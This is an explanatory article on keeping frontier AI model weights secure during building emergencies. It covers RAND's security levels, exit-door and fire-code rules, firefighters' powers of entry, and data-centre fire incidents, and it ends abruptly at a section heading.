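# Keeping frontier model weights secure during fires, medical emergencies and outages

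## What are model weights, and why would an emergency expose them?

Model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model does its job well, and anyone with a readable copy can then run the model. Companies that build the most capable systems, called frontier models, mostly keep their weights secret and store them in guarded data centres, behind locked doors and login checks. Those doors and logins have exceptions for emergencies. People must be able to leave a burning building, firefighters and medics must be able to enter it, and engineers need some way into a computer system whose normal login has failed. A thief could use one of these exceptions to take the weights out of the data centre without permission, which is called exfiltration.

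The weights are an attractive target because they hold the result of nearly everything a developer has spent. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose scale for weight security is now used by laboratories and their critics, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024, and an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

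The developer also loses control over how the model is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards against misuse are in the weights, and someone who holds the weights can train those safeguards away. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, ranked this loss of control as far worse than the loss of intellectual property in the talk *Security*. More capable models could do more harm if stolen. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, some current models may rival the best-resourced attackers at hacking, and a stolen copy could speed up cyberattacks or help someone cause a pandemic.

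### Stored, moving and in use

Most copies of a model's weights are files stored on drives. The weights move when engineers copy them from the training machines to storage, or from storage to the servers that handle customers' requests. They are in use when a server has loaded them into working memory and is computing with them.

Weights can be stored, in transit or in use, and each state has its own key. A stored file is encrypted and unreadable without its key. RAND recommends keeping all such keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases them only to authorised users and machines, so that nobody finds the file and its key in the same place. When weights are in transit, the sending and receiving machines agree on a temporary key for that connection only. Weights in use are harder to protect because an ordinary chip has to work on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing,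 which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing, partly closes that gap with keys held inside the processor. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND still judged it too immature for production.

How exposed the weights are in an emergency depends on their state at the time. If an encrypted drive goes missing during an evacuation, little is lost beyond the drive itself, provided the key did not go with it. A running server is a greater risk because it holds readable weights or the means to read them. An engineer with emergency permissions may be able to reach the key without going near the building.

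### The size of the thing

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so this example assumes one trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which is in line with the estimates for GPT-4 that RAND used. Network speeds are measured in bits, eight to the byte, so the file is 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours, at 100 megabits per second, and 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that weights can be made much smaller, which would shorten both times. The study covers theft over networks and leaves out insiders with physical access.

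The weights file's large size helps defenders because copying it takes time. A 44-hour transfer gives a monitoring team almost two days to notice it, and a hard cap on outgoing traffic can stretch that to weeks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes such a cap, enforced in hardware, in its second-highest security level. The experts consulted for the report disagreed heatedly about the cap. Some thought it incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

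Neither camp's argument applies to theft by portable drive. Two terabytes fit on one ordinary drive, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying it out of the building. That takes physical controls, which a fire alarm interrupts: guards, searches, a ban on personal devices near the machines, and a record of who enters and leaves.

### Three exceptions, and who might use them

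The first exception is for people leaving. People can die if they are trapped inside, so the usual exit checks stop when the alarm sounds, and a crowd walks out with whatever people were carrying.

Rescuers create a separate security problem because firefighters and paramedics need to enter rooms that are normally open only to named staff. Nobody at the site has vetted these responders, and the employees who would usually escort visitors may be outside at the assembly point.

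Engineers may need to override logins even when no alarm has sounded. If the identity provider (the service other systems rely on to check who a user is) goes down, the people who must repair it cannot log in the usual way. They instead use break-glass access, a login prepared in advance for that situation. Someone stealing weights this way would probably copy them over a network, so limits on network traffic would still help, though they are useless against someone who pockets a drive.

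A thief might exploit a real emergency or fake one. The thief cannot choose when a real fire happens, so they must already be in place or arrive very quickly, but the danger means staff cannot slow anyone down to check a bag. Faking an emergency lets the thief choose the time, but it leaves an alarm with no fire, which gives investigators somewhere to start. The person at the door can seldom tell the difference in the first few minutes and has to treat every alarm as real. Checks on whether the alarm was real and what is missing come later, when people are safe.

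The risk also differs between outsiders, who first have to get in, and insiders, who are already past the doors, may know which machines matter and may hold a valid login. The emergency exceptions that help an insider most are relaxed exit checks and overrides. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, even though their views on physical attacks in general varied widely.

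### RAND's scale

The scale that laboratories use to describe their protection comes from the same 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Seven of them involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from direct access to sensitive machines to armed break-in and military takeover. The experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed to hold off one of those classes.

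| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Physical measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | The cloud provider's ordinary data-centre security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards; entry for authorised people only; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and routine ones for unauthorised devices |
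| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guarding; a meticulous log of all access; no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware |

The security levels address insider threats only from SL3 upward. A laboratory can therefore fully meet SL2 without any protection against its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. This gap is especially serious during an evacuation, because most of the people leaving the building are employees.

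An emergency makes several of the 38 vectors easier, including direct physical access, evasion of access controls and the use of a weaker alternative login, though it is not itself one of them. The SL5 benchmark deals strictly with one of the exceptions. It puts security so far ahead of keeping a service running that engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical failure. It also rules out any back-up route to the keys. An operator can accept that rule for logins, where the result is a longer outage, but not for fire exits, which people need to escape.

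### Where the laboratories stand

The few public estimates of the laboratories' actual security levels are guesses by informed people. In May 2025 Thiergart put most frontier laboratories at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures and some "at a much lower security point". Thiergart added that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops. SL2 already forbids that, and people tend to grab their laptops when an alarm goes off.

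The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at individual companies. Its author guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and believes Google DeepMind's statement that it has reached SL2. xAI has claimed that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state, but the author finds this very implausible and notes that xAI offers no justification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that some developers have committed to protecting against crime syndicates and insiders, which is SL3 in substance, while others have made no public commitment.

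Thiergart's figures are a year and a half old, and companies' security may have changed since. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach for everyone, and in 2025 Thiergart did not think the industry was on track for it.

### Has anyone stolen weights?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two findings are compatible if a leak does not count as theft. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and someone passed one on. Neither leak involved a break-in or an emergency.

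The lack of recorded cases is less reassuring than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft. Public evidence gives no base rate for weight theft, in emergencies or at any other time.

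### How often do data centres have emergencies?

Emergencies themselves are better documented. In October 2026 the trade press picked up DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which drew on the Energy Incident Register, an independent public list of incidents compiled from published accounts. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives counts of eight incidents worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025, and 19 in 2026 up to mid-October. The register then held 93 incidents since 2010. Fires and other heat events made up 52 of them, 18 of those major. Battery rooms and uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that bridge a power cut, accounted for 22 of the 93, and backup generators for 15.

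By the time ServerNews wrote about it, the list had grown by 81 incidents to 174. Of the additions, 78 dated from before 2024. The number from 2024 or later rose only from 47 to 50, and their share of the list fell from half to 29 per cent. The count would still rise between 2024 and 2025, from 11 to 20, even if all three of the new recent cases belonged to 2024. But the list nearly doubled within days, so its counts depend on how hard people have searched as well as how often fires happen. An older search by DCD found just 31 reports of data-centre fires between 2003 and March 2021, and its author complained that causes and durations were hard to find.

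However, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) shows that half of the data centre operators surveyed in 2025 by Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, reported an outage with real impact in the previous three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. Power problems caused 45 per cent of the most recent such outages, down from 54 per cent a year earlier.

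Separating counts from rates resolves most of the conflict. Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the number of outages keeps rising because there are many more data centres, while the rate per data centre, or per megawatt of capacity, is falling. Donnellan and colleagues find that major fires have gradually become more frequent, with lithium-ion batteries a clear contributor, but they too think the growing number of data centres may explain part of the increase. For a laboratory planning for its own site, the rate is the relevant figure. It suggests that serious fires are rare and outages are common, so login overrides deserve at least as much preparation as evacuations.

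The plan should also cover alarms without a fire. The share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect accidental activation as one reason. Real fires can do severe damage. In 2025, a lithium-ion battery overheated uncontrollably while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility. The fire injured staff, disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Texas A&M University's *AI’s growing footprint raises fire safety challenges for data centers* describes research there that found the causes of fires overlap, as when a mistake in installing a battery leads to an electrical arc and the arc starts a fire. The researchers want better incident reporting.

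They have a point, because the data leave out relevant events and sites. Neither the register nor Uptime's outage survey counts ambulance calls, or evacuations that ended with everyone back at their desks. Donnellan and colleagues also do not focus on the new AI training sites, since most opened only recently. Companies built some of these sites quickly, with little redundancy, on designs resembling those of cryptocurrency mines, and the authors think AI sites may fail more often than other sites.

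## What must doors do when a fire alarm sounds or the power fails?

In an ordinary workplace, anyone inside must be able to open an exit door immediately, whether or not an alarm is sounding. Building codes call this free egress. The main US code is the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that the International Code Council (ICC) publishes and that states and cities adopt, often with changes. The ICC's *2021 International Building Code* requires exit doors to open from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort", and a single motion, such as pushing a bar, must release every latch and lock on the door. A combination lock or a bolt in an unexpected place would not meet these requirements.

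The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a separate model code, NFPA 101, also called the Life Safety Code. It has much the same rule and requires that the way to release the door be obvious even in the dark. ANSI, the US standards institute, illustrates the danger of locked doors with a fire at a Guatemalan youth shelter that killed 40 teenage girls who were locked in a small room as a punishment.

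Federal workplace rules bind the employer directly. According to OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times, and the door may not have any device that would restrict its emergency use if the device failed. Only prisons and mental institutions may lock people in, and only if supervisors are always on duty and there is a plan for getting everyone out.

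In an early case, the manufacturer Johns-Manville had fitted a research building with a security lock that required staff to press an electronic device before the panic bar (the wide bar that opens a door when pushed) would work. Hillenbrand (1981), replying for OSHA, found that this broke the rule because people in a smoke-filled room might never find the device. A relay that alerted a security monitor when someone opened the door was acceptable because it did not stop or slow anyone. The same distinction applies today, so a laboratory may log every exit or sound an alarm when someone leaves, but the door must still open.

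Local officials, usually in a building department or fire marshal's office, enforce the building and fire codes, which call them the authority having jurisdiction. City of Gresham's *Exit Door Hardware* (2024), for instance, is an Oregon fire department's summary of the state's rules for local owners. In Goodyear, Arizona, fire marshal Michael Brune's office reviews, permits and inspects at least 30 data centres, work that NFPA's *The Data Center Boom* describes as a tug-of-war with some of the world's richest companies. These officials can approve departures from the model codes, so two identical buildings in different cities may have different doors.

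England and Wales have a similar rule but no list of approved locks. *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* requires a "responsible person", normally the employer, to assess the fire risk. Where necessary for safety, anyone who may need an emergency door must be able to open it "easily and immediately". Places of lawful detention are exempt. The order sets no time limit in seconds, and the 15-second delay that US codes allow is hard to reconcile with "immediately". The order also bars revolving doors as dedicated emergency exits, whereas NFPA 101 accepts them for part of a building's exit capacity if the wings fold flat under pressure. The local fire and rescue authority enforces the order at most workplaces and can serve a notice giving the employer at least 28 days to fix a fault.

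### The outer side can usually stay locked

All of these rules govern the way out. ICC's *2021 IBC Code and Commentary* explains that an owner may lock the outside of an exit door with a key, card or code as long as the door opens freely from the inside. On an ordinary door, the outer lock does not have to release when the fire alarm sounds. A February 2026 article on iDigHardware, hardware specialist Lori Greene's website about the codes, confirms that under the 2024 editions a card reader that controls only entry needs no fire alarm connection, with one qualification for fire doors.

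The choice between fail-safe and fail-secure locks matters mainly on this outer side. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. With ordinary exit hardware, people inside can leave in either case because the handle or panic bar works mechanically.

Keeping a fire door latched serves both safety and security. The door must stay latched to hold back flames, so Security Today's *Following the Code* notes that any electric strike on it (the part of the frame that releases the latch) must be fail-secure. Some access systems can keep a latch retracted for long periods, and Greene advises connecting these to the fire alarm so that the latch springs back out when the alarm sounds.

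Some laboratories may still have fail-safe locks that no code required. One reader of the iDigHardware article complained of repeatedly having to add a motion sensor, an exit button and a fail-safe lock to doors whose handles already let people out, "because the code says so". John Woestman of the lock makers' trade body, the Builders Hardware Manufacturers Association (BHMA), told Locksmith Ledger's *Codes in Context* that officials had been enforcing exit rules on access systems that had no effect on exit. The 2024 codes include a clarification meant to stop this. If an inspector demands a fail-safe lock for a server hall, it is worth asking which code section requires it, because an unnecessary one leaves the door unlocked from the outside whenever the power fails.

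Stairwell doors are the important exception, because smoke can fill a stairwell while people are in it, and they then need a way back onto a floor to look for another exit. The 2021 IBC let owners lock the stair side of these doors if someone could unlock them all at once from a fire command centre or a single point inside the main entrance. The 2024 edition also requires them to unlock automatically when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. ICC's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2023) gives the reason that, in high-rise buildings, people may need to change floors before anyone has reached the command centre. The doors unlock but stay latched, so they still hold back smoke.

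An architect pointed out to Greene that, in a building with several tenants, this would let anyone in the stairs onto every company's floor, and Greene agreed. But doors from the stairs to the street may stay locked on the outside.

NFPA 101 partly solves this problem. Its rule on stair doors applies to stairs serving more than four storeys, and the draft of the next edition from NFPA (2024) keeps an option called selected re-entry. Under this option, some floors may stay locked from the stairs if people can leave the stairs on at least two levels, including the top floor or the one below it, with no more than four storeys between them. Signs must direct people to the nearest door that opens. A laboratory on one floor of a tall building could use this option to keep its door locked from the stairs throughout an alarm, if the local code permits it.

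### Electric locks on the way out

Owners often want some control over the inside of the door as well. UCSF's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0002* (2026), written for buildings of the University of California, San Francisco, rules out locking the exit and relying on the fire alarm to release it, because people may have to flee a gas leak, an earthquake or an attacker when no fire alarm has sounded. The codes permit a few other arrangements.

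Hardware release restricts people the least. A magnet holds the door shut, and pressing the handle or panic bar trips a switch inside it that cuts the magnet's power. The person leaving may not notice that the lock is electric. Because the door already opens on demand, neither model code requires the lock to release on a fire alarm, but it must release when the power fails.

With sensor release, a detector unlocks the door when someone approaches. Because detectors can miss people, there must also be a marked button within five feet of the door that directly cuts power to the lock for at least 30 seconds. The lock must also release if it loses power or if the fire alarm or sprinklers activate, and it must stay released until someone resets the alarm. NFPA 101 doesn't require manual alarm boxes to unlock the door, but Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Understanding NFPA 101 for mission critical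 facilities* warns that the local authority may.

A magnetic lock holds the door against people on both sides, so releasing it to let people out also lets people in. A separate latch that stays locked from the outside solves this, and fire doors need a latch anyway. Hardware release with such a latch is therefore a better choice for a server hall than a magnet and sensor without one.

Delayed egress is the only arrangement open to most businesses that keeps people from leaving immediately. Someone pushes the bar for up to three seconds, a local alarm sounds, and the door opens no more than 15 seconds later, or 30 if the local authority approves. Nobody can cancel the countdown once it starts. A sign must instruct people to push until the alarm sounds and state how long they will wait. Afterwards someone has to rearm the lock by hand, which gives security staff a reason to check who left.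 The building needs sprinklers throughout or an approved automatic detection system, and the IBC allows most occupants to meet only one such door on their way out. NFPA 101 sets no such limit in most types of building, according to a June 2026 comparison on iDigHardware.

The delay must turn off when sprinklers or automatic fire detectors activate, and when the lock loses power. It can therefore slow someone stealing a drive on an ordinary day, but not someone carrying one out during a fire evacuation. A commenter on the June article pointed out that a manual alarm box need not release the lock, since a shoplifter could otherwise use it to bypass the delay. That helps a laboratory too, although local officials may take a stricter view.

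Loss of power here means that the lock itself loses power, which may not coincide with a blackout in the street. The codes are unclear on whether a delayed-egress lock may have battery backup. Greene reports that good practice is to power locks from a standby supply shared with the fire alarm, rather than from their own battery, so that the locks and the alarm stay coordinated. In a data centre with generators, a power cut would then release the doors only if the standby supply also failed. Sites have outages much more often than serious fires, so the wiring deserves attention at the design stage.

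Under controlled egress, the strictest arrangement, people inside cannot open the door until staff, an alarm or a power failure releases it. The codes allow this only in health care, for patients who might come to harm if they left unsupervised, such as people with dementia or newborn babies. Offices, factories and warehouses do not qualify. All clinical staff must be able to open the doors, and the evacuation plan must describe how. The codes waive the automatic release for some psychiatric and maternity units.

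### What kind of building is a data centre?

The IBC sorts buildings into occupancy groups by use and hazard, and the group determines which locks an owner may fit. The 2024 edition defines "data center" but does not assign it to a group, so officials have to pick the closest match. *Data Centers, the I‑Codes and a New Data Center Guideline* (McOsker, 2026) reports that they have used business (Group B), moderate-hazard factory (F-1) and moderate-hazard storage (S-1).

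Business (Group B) was once the natural choice for data centres because it listed "electronic data processing". The 2024 edition changed those words to "electronic data entry". According to ICC's training slides, data entry is office work, whereas data processing is mostly automated, takes place in buildings that only maintenance staff enter, and fits the factory group better. Proposal G38-25 would put all data centres in F-1. In March 2026 it was still awaiting a public comment hearing, and ICC was preparing a separate data centre guideline that it expected to cover physical security.

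NFPA 101 is no more definite. A Consulting-Specifying Engineer article on the 2015 edition argued that a data centre resembles a modern telephone exchange, which NFPA treats as industrial. It suggested the "special-purpose industrial" category, meant for places with a lot of machinery and few people, but cautioned against choosing it for its lighter exit requirements.

The IBC allows delayed egress in all three groups but controlled egress in none of them, which is the owners' main complaint. In 2024 Mark Kuhn, who writes for iDigHardware and has worked on a few data centres, proposed that the codes recognise a new occupancy type for them. Kuhn argued that few people work inside and that the owners want to keep strangers out, keep equipment in and separate one room from another. The owners ask for controlled egress, doors that unlock from the inside only on a fire alarm and stay locked from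 the outside, and vestibules with interlocked doors. Kuhn wrote that some local officials already allowed controlled egress in data centres and that guidance would make their job easier.

A reader who had worked in such buildings disagreed strongly. Many data centres put out fires by flooding a room with gas, because water would ruin the machines, and each protected room has a manual control that releases the gas at once. Anyone inside must leave quickly or risk injury or death. The reader had seen tight control at the entrances and panic bars on most of the exits, and had not seen this arrangement cause a problem. The reader also asked where exemptions would stop if banks and jewellers wanted them too.

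Neither side offered figures, but the reader's argument is stronger. A controlled-egress door does release on automatic detection, which answers part of the objection, but only if every gas release also sends a signal to every lock. If someone discharges the gas by mistake and one connection is faulty, the person inside is trapped with the gas. Kuhn's argument is also weaker for model weights than it seems. A locked exit stops a thief with a drive only until the alarm sounds, when it would open like any other door. It would add protection only on ordinary days, when guards and searches are available anyway.

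### Control vestibules

One of the three changes Kuhn wanted has since been made, with conditions. It concerns control vestibules, small rooms with two doors, only one of which can be open at a time. This makes it harder for a second person to follow an employee in. Data centres already use them, but the IBC had no rules for them on exit routes outside prisons, so each one needed local approval. iDigHardware (2025) distinguishes control vestibules, which let people through one door at a time, from the sallyports used in prisons, which normally stop people from passing.

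Woestman and two ICC committees wrote the new rules. *E61-24* (Woestman, Grove and O'Neil, 2024) uses the example of a butterfly house at a Milwaukee museum, where a staff member watches two doors so that no butterflies escape with the visitors. BHMA lists the proposal among those approved for the 2027 IBC, but iDigHardware (2026) reports that NFPA rejected a similar proposal for the 2027 edition of NFPA 101. The IBC version takes effect only where a state or city adopts the 2027 edition, though an owner can cite it earlier when asking for local approval.

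The room behind the vestibule may have an occupant load of up to 49 people in a factory or storage building, but only 10 in a business building. Reclassifying data centres as F-1 (factory) would therefore allow vestibules for many server halls that are too large for them under Group B (business).

The main danger is that one door fails to close and the interlock keeps the other shut. Each door therefore needs an override switch, with a sign, on the side people leave from. Pressing the switch must directly cut power to the lock for at least 30 seconds. If the owner designed the vestibule to hold people back for security, the switch may go in another place the local authority approves, which could presumably be a guard's desk. The interlock must also switch off when sprinklers or smoke detectors activate and when its power fails. People must not have to pass through more than one control vestibule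 on the way out.

Under these rules, the interlock switches off so that both doors can open at once, but the card lock on the outer side does not have to release. Woestman and colleagues state that the IBC typically does not regulate the entry side of a vestibule as long as people can get out. If the owner wires the interlock and the entry lock as separate systems, the entry lock can stay locked when an alarm releases the interlock.

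### Electrical rooms

In April 2026 Greene considered whether an owner may put delayed egress on an electrical room, a question that arose from the data centre boom. The IBC requires panic bars on the exits of transformer vaults, battery rooms and modular data centres, and on rooms with large electrical equipment (800 amperes or more) where the door is within 25 feet of the working space. The bars are meant to let someone hurt or blinded in an explosion get out by falling against the door. Manufacturers sell panic bars with a built-in delay, and Greene found nothing in the text that prohibited them in these rooms.

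Greene still thought it seemed "like a terrible idea", in the words of the iDigHardware post, because the seconds between an explosion and the fire alarm could be critical. Nearly everyone who replied agreed. One noted that the lock would delay only authorised staff, and a local official would refuse to approve it. Suggested alternatives included an exit alarm with no delay, and a card reader on the inside that records who leaves. Battery and power-supply rooms, where the weights are not kept, also account for a large share of the data-centre fires on record. Strict control over who gets in would provide more protection than delaying people on the way out, without endangering anyone.

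### From the server hall to the street

The table covers one exit route from a US building under the 2024 IBC, starting in a server hall on an upper floor. The hall's door has ordinary exit hardware on the inside and a fail-secure lock with a card reader on the outside. A second door leads from the corridor into the stairs, and a third, which has delayed egress, leads from the stairs to the street. "Alarm" means that smoke detectors or sprinklers have activated, and "power loss" means that the locks have lost both their main and standby power.

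| Door and side | Normal use | Alarm | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hall door, from the hall | Opens at once | Opens at once | Opens at once |
| Server hall door, from the corridor | Locked; opens with a card | Locked; opens with a card | Locked; opens with a key |
| Stair door, from the corridor | Opens at once | Opens at once | Opens at once |
| Stair door, from the stairs | Locked; opens with a card | Unlocked but latched; anyone can open it | Unlocked but latched; anyone can open it |
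| Street door, from the stairs | Opens within 15 seconds of a push | Opens at once | Opens at once |
| Street door, from the street | Locked | Locked | Locked |

The lock on the stair side of the stair door is the only one on the way in that releases in an emergency. A person already in the stairs can then reach the corridor, but not the server hall. If smoke drives people out of the stairs, they will need another exit, so the corridor has to lead to one without passing through the hall. UCSF's bulletin recommends settling such questions when the floor plan is drawn, since stairs and detectors are difficult to add at the end of construction. Firefighters will need their own way to open doors from the locked side, often a key kept in a secure box on the site.

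The table also applies only when the doors are closed. During an evacuation people hold doors open for one another, which lets others enter from the locked side. Automatic closers shut a door once the last person lets go, but until then only someone watching the doorway can tell who is going in.

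## How do firefighters and medics get in?

Firefighters get into a locked data centre by using a key the owner has left for them, by having a guard open the doors, or by force. In England and the United States, they don't need permission to enter during a fire. Medics have weaker powers of entry and usually depend on someone to let them in. People the laboratory has never vetted may therefore end up beside the machines that hold the weights, and no ordinary employee can go with them into a smoke-filled room.

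### From the call to the handover

The fire service often learns of a data-centre fire through an automatic alarm. The alarm panel alerts a guard or a monitoring company, which calls the emergency number, and a dispatcher sends the nearest crews. The first officer to arrive becomes the incident commander and passes command to someone more senior if the fire grows. The site's managers can advise the commander but no longer give orders. The commander still needs one of them at the entrance, because they know which detector went off, who is missing and where the electrical switches are.

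Crews search well beyond the burning room. At a shopping centre fire in Hillsboro, Oregon, firefighters searched the building for people, checked the neighbouring units for flames, let smoke out through the roof, and shut off the power and gas, according to the city. In a data centre, the same routine could take crews through server halls where nothing is burning.

OSHA's rules require firefighters to enter dangerous smoke at least two at a time, wearing breathing apparatus, with at least two more standing by outside. A security guard has neither the equipment nor the training to go in with them. But the commander keeps track of which firefighters are inside, for their safety, and a laboratory can later ask for that record and compare it with its own.

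After the flames are out, fire crews keep control of the building while they look for hidden hot spots, clear the smoke and test the air, and an investigator may want the room left untouched. During this time, the only people near the machines may be outsiders. After a 2023 fire at a data centre in Waltham, Massachusetts, staff had to wait outside because the air contained hazardous levels of carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cyxtera fire in Boston was caused by electrical fault*.

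### The right to enter and to cut the power

If an authorised firefighter in England reasonably believes that a fire has broken out, the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets them do whatever they reasonably think necessary to put it out or to protect people and property. They may break in without the occupier's consent and keep other people off the premises. Obstructing them without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

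The US Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find the cause. Investigators who return later generally need the owner's consent or a warrant. The International Fire Code, which many states and cities adopt, lets the officer in charge investigate reported fires as well as visible ones. The officer may also send away anyone who is not helping to fight the fire or save property, which could easily include a laboratory's guards. These powers have no exception for trade secrets.

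Before a fire, owners have more say over who enters. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a business may turn away a fire inspector who has no warrant. South Korea's government data centre also kept inspectors out, and that made its fire harder to fight.

The fire code also lets officials have the electricity disconnected so that crews can work safely. Firefighters usually leave high-voltage switches to the site's electricians or the power company. Data centres are hard to shut down because they draw power from the grid, generators that start automatically, and batteries that stay live after everything else is off. In Waltham, fire officials enforced a shutdown of the whole site, which caused a multi-day failure of Oracle's business software, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Fire at Cyxtera data center causes Oracle NetSuite outage*. Investigators never settled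 how the fire started, but they thought a breaker had most likely tripped and the generators had then fed power back into it, making it arc and burn. Crews who know of such cases have good reason to stop the generators too.

If the power is shut off during a fire, the power-loss rules for doors take effect, and locks, cameras and card readers run on whatever batteries they have. The servers also stop, and the readable weights in their working memory soon disappear. A full shutdown therefore removes one target but leaves others, such as stored drives, less well guarded.

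### Key boxes

A key box is a small safe, mounted on the outside of a building, that holds the keys firefighters need. It saves the crew the time it takes to break down a door and saves the owner the cost of replacing it. Under the International Fire Code, the local fire official may require a box wherever locked doors would delay a rescue. The official approves the model and location and decides which keys go inside. An owner who changes a lock must report it immediately and supply the new key.

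Only the fire department should be able to open the box. Many departments keep the key to it in a locked holder on the fire engine. A crew member enters a personal code to release the key, and the holder records the time. Some newer boxes are electronic and keep their own record. An owner can also wire the box to the building's security alarm, so guards know whenever someone opens it.

If the official leaves the laboratory any choice, its main decision is whether to put a key to the server hall in the box. Keys to the outer doors, stairs and electrical rooms cover much of what a crew needs in the first minutes, and a round-the-clock guard can bring the rest. But if the guard has evacuated or can't be found, the crew will break down the hall door, which makes the hall harder to secure afterwards. An access card in the box would leave an entry in the door log, and the laboratory could cancel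 it if it went missing. The card wouldn't work if the reader had no power, though, so a metal key has to be available somewhere.

### Hillsboro: a fire in a power room

On 22 May 2025 the alarm system at a Digital Realty data centre in Hillsboro reported a fire. A dozen firefighters were at the scene, according to CRN's *Authorities*, which draws on the fire department's investigation report. The first of them reached double doors on the second floor at about 10:20 a.m. and heard small explosions on the other side. They opened the doors and found smoke from floor to ceiling. A power cabinet was on fire and still energised. The crew held the flames back with carbon dioxide and dry-chemical extinguishers while they waited for someone to cut the power.

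The fire stayed in that one room, and Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026) confirms that everyone got out unhurt. The building lost power for hours. *Failure Event*, an entry in the incident database of the electricity research institute EPRI, reports that the fire took five hours to put out. However, it also places the fire in a battery room, and the operator later ruled out lithium-ion batteries as the cause. Neither CRN nor Risk Logic identifies who switched off the power or mentions anyone moving equipment out of the building.

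Firefighters had no obvious reason to touch a server in Hillsboro, but the investigation later made details of the room public. Digital Realty gave the investigator its security logs, which showed that staff had checked the room on their rounds the night before. CRN then obtained the investigation report through a public records request and published the room's name and dimensions and the model of the cabinet. Some US states exempt security-sensitive documents from such requests. Before handing over floor plans or logs, a laboratory should find out whether its state does and mark the sensitive parts.

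### The Gulf: the fire department controls the power

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, what Amazon first called "objects" hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and caused a fire. The fire department shut off both the power supply to the facility and the generators, according to an Amazon update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* gives the time of that update as 9:41 p.m., about five hours after the strike, when Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

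In a later statement, Amazon attributed the damage to drones. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), two sites in the Emirates were hit directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon added that the strikes had disrupted the power supply and "in some cases" led to firefighting that caused water damage. It did not say at which of the three sites crews had fought fires. A month later, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company facility after another Iranian attack, but did not name the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's operations there had been damaged.

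Amazon's statements don't include how many firefighters went in or how long they were inside. They do show that Amazon could not decide when power would return to its machines or to the security equipment on the same supply. In September 2026, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the part of its network hit by the first strike. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon is replacing the damaged infrastructure, which means somebody has to keep track of the damaged drives.

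### Daejeon: a site the firefighters did not know

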